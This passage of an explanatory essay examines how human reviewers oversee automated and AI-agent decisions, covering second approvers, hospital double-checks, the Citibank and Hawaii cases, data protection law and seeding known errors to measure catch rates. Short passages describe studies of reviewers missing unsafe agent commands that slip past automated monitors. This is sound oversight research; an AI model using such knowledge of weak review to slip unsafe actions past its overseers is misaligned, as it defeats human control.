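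The person named on a decision is not always the one blamed, however. The patients in the Cigna case sued the company, not the doctors whose names were on the denials. Records of the signatures may be part of the reason, because their volume and speed pointed to a company process more than to one careless doctor.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. These policies depend on people spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do this.

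Green thinks rules that require a person to confirm an algorithm's recommendations do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a government agency wants to use an algorithm to decide who gets housing benefit, but the algorithm is too unreliable for the job. Critics object, and the agency replies that an official will confirm every decision. That reply weakens the objection, so the agency adopts the algorithm, and the official confirms most of what it recommends. When the algorithm makes a serious mistake, the agency can blame the official.

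Before an agency uses the system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers, organisations and users should share the work of overseeing AI agents, but that nearly all of it now falls on users, who have almost none of the tools they would need.

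Green's evidence is a stronger reason to distrust oversight as an excuse for using a system than to remove the reviewer. If an organisation is going to use the system anyway, a weak reviewer may be better than none, as the students in Skitka's study were. But the reassurance of having a reviewer may lead an organisation to use a system it would otherwise have rejected.

### Why leaving people unnamed could be worse

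Defenders of naming reply that it is no fairer to leave responsibility with nobody in particular. If "Accounts" confirms the supplier's new bank details, the clerk can assume the manager phoned the supplier, and the manager can assume the clerk did. After the fraud, each can honestly say the check was someone else's job. The supplier also has nobody to ask for an explanation.

Naming a person can also protect them. A manager who must personally approve a payment has a good reason to withhold approval until she has called to check it. Without a defined role, she may seem to be interfering in a decision left to the software.

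As well as the manager, the company can name the director who decided to use the AI system and the person who set the manager's workload. If the manager had 20 seconds for each payment, the person who set that limit should have to explain it. Naming these people answers part of the moral crumple zone objection and is consistent with Green's view that someone should be responsible for the decision to adopt a system.

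Supporters who take the criticism seriously attach conditions to naming someone. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that effective overseers need enough power to change what happens, enough access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Htin would treat an organisation as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities, especially for high-risk uses. Under these conditions, the accounts manager would need time, competence and the power to refuse.

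If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking 40 payments a day takes six hours and 40 minutes. If the company gives the reviewer only one hour, she can properly check at most six, even if its policy requires her to check all 40.

A reviewer can become less competent while doing the job. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. A manager who no longer matches invoices herself may forget what an unusual one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and keeping up their skills in the underlying work. Htin adds that people should train on the system's failures as well as its normal operation.

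Even with a "reject" button, the manager has little power to refuse a payment if her bonus falls whenever a supplier complains, or if her director routinely releases the payments she stops. The director may sometimes be right to overrule her. When he overrules her, the record should name him as the approver and keep her refusal, so that she is not held responsible for a payment she tried to stop.

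## Adding a second approver

A company can require a second person, such as its treasurer, to approve payments in case the accounts manager lets a fraudulent one through. This helps only if the treasurer notices frauds that the manager misses, and ordinary office arrangements can make that unlikely.

### Ways to combine two people

Banks commonly use a maker-checker arrangement, in which a maker prepares a payment and a checker examines and releases it. In the invoice case, the AI system and the manager would together do the maker's job. The treasurer, as checker, would receive a fully prepared payment with the manager's name on it.

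The company could ask for two independent reviews instead. The manager and the treasurer would each get the invoice, the email and the supplier's file, and decide without knowing the other's answer. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches suggests this design, because it requires separate verification.

Two people can also work at the same screen, as a pilot and co-pilot do. They can point things out to each other, but one may hear the other's opinion before forming their own.

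In any of these designs, the payment should go out only if both people approve it. A company might instead send each request to two people and pay as soon as either confirms, to avoid delays when someone is away. But if each person independently misses 40% of frauds, both will stop a fraud only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The company would then pay 64% of frauds, compared with 40% with one approver.

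### The arithmetic of independence

Take the 1,000 yearly payments to new or changed accounts, 150 of them wrong. A manager who catches 60% of the wrong ones lets 60 through. Let $m_1$ be the share she misses, and let $m_{2|1}$ be the share of those missed payments that the treasurer also misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \, m_{2|1}.$$

If the treasurer also misses 40% of errors, independently of her, $m_{2|1}$ is 40% and 16% of errors get past both of them. If he approves whatever she approves, $m_{2|1}$ is 100% and 40% get past both, so requiring his signature catches no additional errors.

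Two people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some frauds are harder to spot than others. Suppose each person misses 10% of crude forgeries and 70% of skilful ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each person then misses 40% of all forgeries. Crude forgeries get past both people 1% of the time and skilful ones 49% of the time, an average of 25%.

| Who reviews | Both miss | Wrong payments made, of 150 |
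|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 40% (she misses) | 60 |
| Treasurer's misses unrelated to hers | 16% | 24 |
| Half the frauds are hard for both | 25% | about 38 |
| Treasurer always follows her | 40% | 60 |

The treasurer's value as a second approver therefore depends on how many of the manager's mistakes he catches, and his own catch rate is a poor measure of that. In Anthropic's experiment, people added little to the automated check because they caught few of the commands it missed.

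Several things raise $m_{2|1}$. If both people read the AI system's recommendation, "Pay. The invoice matches the order", it can mislead both in the same way. If both use a screen that omits where the account number came from, neither has a reason to question the number. And if the treasurer can see that the manager has signed, he may assume that she phoned the supplier.

The manager may also check less carefully because she knows the treasurer will look. If having a colleague raised each person's miss rate from 40% to 65%, about 42% of errors would get past both of them, even if their misses were independent. That is slightly worse than the 40% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

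### Crews in the simulator

Skitka used the experiment with 144 students described earlier to test whether a second person reduces automation bias. In it, 48 students flew the simulator alone and the other 96 formed 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot kept the target centred and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

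The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Averaged across crews and individuals, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000) and concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make either error.

The data don't quite support "equally likely", because an experiment of this size could have missed a reduction of half an error per crew. But it would very probably have found a statistically significant difference if crew members had acted as two independent reviewers. If a crew followed a wrong instruction only when both people independently failed to stop it, an overall average of 3.25 errors would imply about 3.9 for individuals and 2.6 for crews.

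The co-pilots worked under nearly all the conditions that make two people likely to miss the same mistake. They saw the same aid on the same screen at the same time as the pilots, and they had arithmetic to do. They also couldn't block an instruction themselves, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button. A treasurer with his own "reject" button would have more power. Researchers at NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted in crews, but they didn't test pilots working alone, so their study can't show whether the second pilot helped.

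Skitka had reasons to expect either result. People sometimes perform better when someone else is present, but they tend to put in less effort when they share a task. In one earlier experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

### Double-checking drugs in hospitals

Hospitals have used second approvers for decades. Before giving a high-risk drug, a nurse often has to ask a colleague to check it. In an independent check, the colleague works out the drug and dose from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives part of the answer, for example by saying "This is five milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The colleague then expects to see five milligrams and may miss an error.

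*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. The review concluded that there was insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the review as finding that double-checking is ineffective, which overstates the result, because few of the studies could have shown whether double-checking works.

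The largest randomised trial of double-checking, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. The error rate was 29% lower with two nurses than with one, at 2.12 per thousand doses compared with 2.98. But errors also fell on all the wards as the trial went on, and the researchers relied on staff to report some kinds of error. Another trial, of insulin injections, seemed to favour double-checking until the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the doses. They also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group but from medical records in the other group, which would make double-checking look better than it was.

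The most encouraging result came from a simulation in which researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double check, or midazolam, a sedative that did not. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. The wrong dose was caught by 9% of pairs with single checking and 33% with double checking. For the wrong drug, the rates were 54% and 100%.

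These gains are larger than two independent checks would produce. If one nurse catches 9% of errors, two working independently should catch about 17%. Chance could explain the excess, since the difference for the wrong dose was not statistically significant. Nurses may also be more careful with insulin. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose.

None of this says much about independent checks on real wards, where they may hardly happen. Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for most drugs and explained in detail how to do one. For the 3,563 doses that needed a check, the nurses did this:

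| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Many of these errors were minor, because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so primed checking showed no clear benefit. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether those worked.

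Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The researchers estimated that the checks would take about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year.

Double-checking looked more effective when nurses chose it. They asked a colleague to check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require a double-check. The error rate was 29 per 100 for those doses and 37 per 100 for the rest, even though nearly all of these checks were also primed. Perhaps a nurse who is unsure about a dose asks a more useful question than one who needs a signature. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. A company could cheaply copy this by letting the manager request a second opinion on any payment that worries her.

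*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, helps explain why independent checks are rare. Two nurses had to sign for each dose, and when they were short of staff and time, they used primed checks to satisfy the rule. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. An accounts manager could ask the same about payments to a supplier the company pays every week.

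The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works to prevent drug errors, accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues for using independent checks judiciously. The Sydney results don't contradict this, because requiring thousands of checks a week in a hospital is quite different from using them judiciously.

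### Three people who believed the same thing

In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost US$900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, although three people had handled and approved the payment. AI was not involved. Citibank administered a loan to Revlon and had meant to pass on only about US$7.8 million in interest. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described what went wrong in his February 2021 ruling.

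For this transaction, Citibank's software required staff to enter a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. They had to enter that account in three fields, but the maker entered it in only one. A checker reviewed his work, and then a senior Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three people believed that one field was enough, contrary to the software's manual.

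Staff received a warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop.

If three people each miss 40% of errors independently, only 6.4% of errors get past all three. Here the reviews were not independent, because the checker and the senior manager shared the same wrong belief, so the maker's entry looked correct to both. A fourth person with that belief would probably have approved it too. Someone who knew nothing about the software could have caught the mistake by comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due.

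Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers refused. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports their argument that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake. Furman ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. The case can't show how many errors the same procedure had stopped before, because errors that are caught in time don't lead to lawsuits.

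### One person who believed something different

Hawaii's false missile alert, which also did not involve AI, shows how a second person could have helped. On 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change. A recorded message included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal thought a missile was coming. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, he chose the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and he confirmed. The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alert system.

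The officer later told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he had been "100 percent sure" the threat was real. The prompt could have stopped an accidental alert, but he sent this one deliberately because he had misjudged the threat.

The other warning officers who heard the message knew it was an exercise. McGinnis (2018) therefore concluded in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, that requiring another officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a colleague who believed he had minutes to decide might have deferred to someone so confident.

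Hawaii then began requiring two people to sign off on both tests and live alerts, Fowlkes told a House subcommittee (*Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, 2018). Under this rule, a real warning must wait for a second person when every minute matters. The rule also wouldn't help if the recording misled both officers. Connecticut Public's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC recommended dropping "This is not a drill" from drills, which would remove that source of confusion for everyone.

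### When a second approval is worth its cost

The treasurer is less likely to make the same mistakes as the manager if the company hides her decision from him. The software should send each payment to both of them at once and reveal their decisions only after both have answered. If he received only the payments she had approved, he would know her decision even with her name removed from the screen. Reviewing the payments she rejects adds a modest amount of work for him.

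Giving the two approvers different evidence probably matters more. The manager could start from the invoice and the email. The treasurer would see neither the email nor the AI system's recommendation, and would get the account number by phoning the supplier. Even if the fraudster's email persuaded the manager, it couldn't persuade the treasurer, because he wouldn't have read it. He might miss problems that only the email reveals, but the manager is there to look for those.

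The treasurer also needs separate authority. He should be able to refuse a payment without the manager's agreement, and she shouldn't decide his bonus. Koyama and colleagues mention that junior nurses may leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected, and a junior clerk asked to check a director's payment is in a similar position. Separate authority can also stop a dishonest manager from paying herself, as long as the software refuses to accept one person in both roles. But Citibank's final approver was senior to the others and still shared their mistake, so an approver with separate authority still needs different evidence.

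At the earlier prices of £1.50 for a short review and £20 for each good payment held up, having the treasurer review the 1,000 payments to new accounts would cost about £2,300 a year. This assumes he wrongly rejects 5% of good payments, as she does, which would hold up about 40 more. If his misses were independent of hers, he would stop 36 more frauds, at about £64 each. If he caught only one in ten of the frauds she had approved, he would stop six, at about £385 each. Phone calls would raise these costs, but even several times as much would be worth paying to stop an £18,400 fraud.

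## Telling real review from a formality

If a treasurer paid to check the manager's work just clicks "approve", the approval record will contain the same name, time and decision as after a careful review. Regulators face the same problem when a company says that one of its staff, rather than its software, refused someone a loan. Data protection law therefore sets out when a person's part in a decision counts.

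### What the law counts as human involvement

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company can avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer, so it may be tempted to add one in name only. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how EU data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017. Article 22 still applies if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

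In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides whether to lend. A loan officer's signature may therefore make little legal difference if the score has effectively determined the decision.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million under these rules over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the regulator said the accounts were deactivated without human involvement. Uber said it would appeal and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The dispute is about whether anyone reviewed the decisions at all, so it may not settle how much review is enough.

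In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". This part of the Act, fully in force since 5 February 2026, does not define "meaningful" but lets a minister do so by regulation. The Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services, requiring only that the process include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Passive confirmation would seem to pass that test even if the reviewer never opened the request.

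The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed a stricter reading for everyone else in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when her review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
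- take into account the relevant data.

She should do this for every decision before the company applies it, and the company should record how she was involved. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August 2026 that the final guidance was still to come and that a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027.

California's rules on automated decisions count a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The state approved the rules in September 2025, but according to Rijo, the duties on automated decisions don't apply until 1 January 2027.

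The ICO's draft says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions would get no review. This could conflict with the advice to ask reviewers less often so that they stay alert. A UK company can instead treat a decision as automated, provided it tells the person affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Automated decisions with a serious appeal process may protect people better than review by someone who has two seconds for each case.

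These laws protect individuals, so they would not usually cover a payment to a supplier company. Their conditions are still a useful checklist for the accounts manager's job, but she could meet every one and still miss most frauds. It would also be hard to prove that she had stopped checking. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists usually need many observations to detect a bias, so a single decision rarely shows automation bias. They say it is an open question whether anyone will develop standardised tests for it, and they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records.

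### Approval rates and time on screen

The most obvious record to examine is how often the reviewer agrees with the AI system, but routine agreement alone is weak evidence about the quality of review, as the override rate for drug alerts was. In 2019, the ICO warned companies to look for reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed the output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The law might treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated.

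Suppose the invoice system has a bad year and gets 300 of its 10,000 payments wrong. These three managers all approve 97% of them:

| Manager | Wrong payments stopped (of 300) | Correct payments stopped (of 9,700) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every payment correctly | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches 60% of the wrong ones | 180 | 120 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 9 | 291 | 97% |

The approval rate also changes when the software does. If an update cut the errors from 300 to 100, the approval rate of a manager who made no mistakes would rise to 99%. A director who mistook the rise for laziness might set her a target for rejections, which she could meet only by rejecting good payments.

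An approval rate can still expose poor review if the company knows how often the system is wrong. Let $r$ be the share of payments the manager rejects, with $e$, $c$ and $f$ again the error rate, catch rate and false rejection rate. Then

$$r = ec + (1-e)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \le \frac{r}{e}.$$

If 3% of payments are wrong and she rejects only 0.5%, she catches at most one wrong payment in six, even if all her rejections are correct. The company can estimate the error rate $e$ by having someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of the system's recommendations. The formula gives only an upper limit on the catch rate, so it can show that she is reviewing badly but not that she is reviewing well.

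Time on screen has the same weakness, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the doctor is away from the desk. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts look for signs of inattention in decision times, and very short times are good evidence of it. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim.

Longer review times don't reliably mean better review, either. In Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval screens, volunteers who saw the chronological log took longer than those who saw the consequence statement but approved more of the unsafe requests, though the difference in approvals could be due to chance.

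### Planting known errors

The company may never discover the frauds that everyone missed, so it can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it swapped in the text of a dangerous command.

Airports have tested security staff this way for decades, using a method called threat image projection. As a real bag passes through the X-ray machine, the software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image on the screen. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that it was a test, then checks the bag without the added picture. If she lets it through, the software shows her what she missed. The airport learns how often each screener catches the added threats without putting real weapons in luggage.

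The accounts department could run a similar test:

1. Someone outside the department copies a real payment and changes the account number to one belonging to the company.
2. The gate attaches a mark that the manager cannot see, and the payment software refuses to pay any marked request, whatever she decides.
3. The manager reviews the request as usual. If she phones the supplier, it will truthfully say that it has not changed banks. The company should warn the supplier beforehand so that the call doesn't alarm it.
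4. Once she has decided, the software tells her that it was a test and labels it as one in the approval record.
5. The real payment goes through the normal process on time.

Using the company's own account keeps the money in the company if the block fails. The company should also tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when. If the software is trained on past approvals, the company has to exclude the tests, or a missed one could train the software to accept the wrong account.

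Changing only the final request tests the manager but not the steps that produced the request. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer may be unable to detect an earlier mistake if her screen doesn't show it. They consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. To test whether the manager has enough information, the company could send its AI system a fake email with new bank details and see whether her screen shows where they came from. This test is more realistic but riskier, because the system might save the fake details to the supplier's file. The company should run it on a copy of its records.

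### How many seeds, and how often

If the manager's observed catch rate is $c$ on $n$ seeds, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

For a catch rate of 80%, this gives:

| Seeds | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points |
| 60 | ±10 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |

Sixty seeds a year is manageable, at slightly more than one a week, but the manager's true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The company would need about 80 seeds before the change and 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. Even a manager who catches all of 20 seeds could still be missing as many as one fraud in seven.

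Planting seeds every day would get a company its answer faster, but people look harder for things they find often. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a tenth of the manager's requests were seeds, she would probably be more alert than usual, and her score would overstate how well she reviews in an ordinary week.

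Recognisable seeds inflate the score too. The manager may notice that the seeds always arrive on Monday morning or come from the same colleague. Suppose she recognises a third of them and catches 40% of the rest. Her measured catch rate would be 60%, but her rate on real frauds might be only 40%. The company can check for this by mixing old seeds with real frauds and asking another member of staff to separate them. If that person can reliably tell them apart, the manager probably can too.

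The seeds should also resemble the mistakes the AI system makes. If every seed is a changed account number, the manager could score 100% and still miss duplicate invoices. Real frauds that suppliers or the bank later report are a useful comparison, even if there are few.

Frequent seeds may still be useful as training. In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. These bursts helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. A company could try giving the manager ten minutes of similar practice each week, but it should leave the results out of her catch rate.

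### Separating judgment from caution

A manager who knows about the seeds could improve her catch rate simply by rejecting more payments. The company therefore also needs her false rejection rate, which it can estimate by investigating a sample of the payments she stopped. With both rates, the company can estimate $d$ from the signal detection model, which is how well she tells good payments from bad ones. Researchers call this estimate sensitivity, or $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"):

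$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1. A manager who rejects payments at random has a $d'$ of 0, however many she rejects.

Here are the results for the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, treating all the decisions made with each screen as if they came from one reviewer:

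| Screen | Catch rate | False rejection rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Consequence linked to evidence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

For the short description, $d'$ is −0.13 − (−1.38), or about 1.26. For the consequence screen, it is 0.70 − (−1.07), or 1.77. If the reviewer saw one safe and one unsafe request and had to pick the unsafe one, she would be right about 81% of the time with a $d'$ of 1.26 and about 90% of the time with 1.77.

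By the same calculation, users of the short description would have caught about 57% of unsafe requests if they had rejected 14.2% of legitimate ones without getting any better at telling the two apart. Greater caution alone would therefore explain about 12 points of the 31-point rise in the catch rate. The other 19 points are consistent with better judgment.

That improvement is uncertain. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in $d'$ would run from about zero to 1.06. The true uncertainty is larger, because each screen's 240 decisions came from only 20 people. If some volunteers were suspicious and others trusting, pooling their decisions would also usually give a lower $d'$ than the average of their individual values.

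Half of the requests in that study were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary this share. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments suggest what might happen when unsafe requests are rare. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report them, but their sensitivity hardly changed. If approval requests worked the same way, $d'$ would carry over to a real office better than the catch rate would. If reviewers became so trusting that they rejected only 2% of legitimate requests, then at the same $d'$ the consequence screen's catch rate would fall from 76% to 39%, and the short description's from 45% to 21%. The consequence screen would still catch nearly twice as many unsafe requests as the short description, but it would miss most of them.

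How cautious the manager should be depends on the cost of a fraud compared with the cost of a delayed payment. Sensitivity doesn't account for these costs, so the company should report both rates along with $d'$.

### A trial of the confirmation gate

With seeded errors and these measures, a group of companies could test whether a gate improves review and whether recording a name adds anything. They would randomly assign their accounts offices to four arrangements:

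| | Record names the person | Record says only "Accounts" |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | Payment waits until a named person confirms it | Payment waits until someone in the office confirms it |
| **No gate** | Payment goes out that evening unless its named owner cancels it | Payment goes out that evening unless someone in the office cancels it |

All the offices would use the same AI system, see the same information and have the same time for review. The researchers would assign whole offices rather than individual payments, because a manager who got used to checking payments with her name on them might check the others as carefully, which would hide the effect of the name.

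In the anonymous offices, the employer must have no way to find out who confirmed a payment. If staff suspected that the IT department could still look this up, they might behave as if the record named them. The researchers could still follow individual reviewers over time by giving each one a code that the employer cannot trace. To limit losses in the offices without a gate, the companies could restrict the trial to small payments and have a separate fraud team check them before the evening run.

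The trial should measure four things:

- **Errors stopped:** the catch rate on seeded errors, along with any real frauds that come to light later.
- **Correct actions blocked:** the false rejection rate, which researchers would find by following up the payments that staff stopped.
- **Delay:** the time from the AI system's recommendation to the payment, including how many suppliers were paid late.
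- **Change over weeks:** the catch rate in the first month compared with the third, since a new procedure may get more attention at first.

Suppose 40 offices take part, ten in each arrangement, and each receives 60 seeds over 12 weeks. This gives 600 seeds per arrangement, but seeds in the same office provide overlapping information because some offices are more careful than others. If $m$ is the number of seeds per office and $\rho$ measures how alike results are within an office, researchers divide the total by

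$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With a plausible $\rho$ of 0.05, this is 3.95, so the 600 seeds give about as much information as 152 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% without names to 75% with them about four times out of five. Detecting a rise of only five points would take roughly ten times as much information. Adding seeds in the same ten offices would help little, because even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 200 independent ones. Doubling the number of offices, with the same number of seeds in each, would raise the equivalent to about 304.

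At 40 payments a day, 60 seeds in 12 weeks would roughly double the number of wrong payments staff see. The catch rates might therefore be too high in every office, but comparisons between the arrangements would still be fair. The researchers should also preregister the trial, so that they can't later pick whichever measure makes the gate look best.

The pattern of results would show what recording a name does:

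| Compared with anonymous offices, the named offices have | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A higher catch rate and the same false rejection rate | Staff tell good payments from bad ones better |
| Higher rates of both kinds but the same $d'$ | Staff are more cautious |
| A higher catch rate that disappears by the third month | The name mattered only while it was new |
| The same rates but longer delays | Staff spend more time without finding more errors |

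Using all four arrangements would also show whether naming someone improves review only when there is also a gate. A named owner may never look at the evening payments if she can ignore them, but she might check them carefully if each one needs her confirmation to go through. If naming someone made no difference with or without a gate, researchers could add a group whose members must explain a random sample of their decisions to an auditor. This would be closer to the laboratory experiments in which accountability reduced errors.
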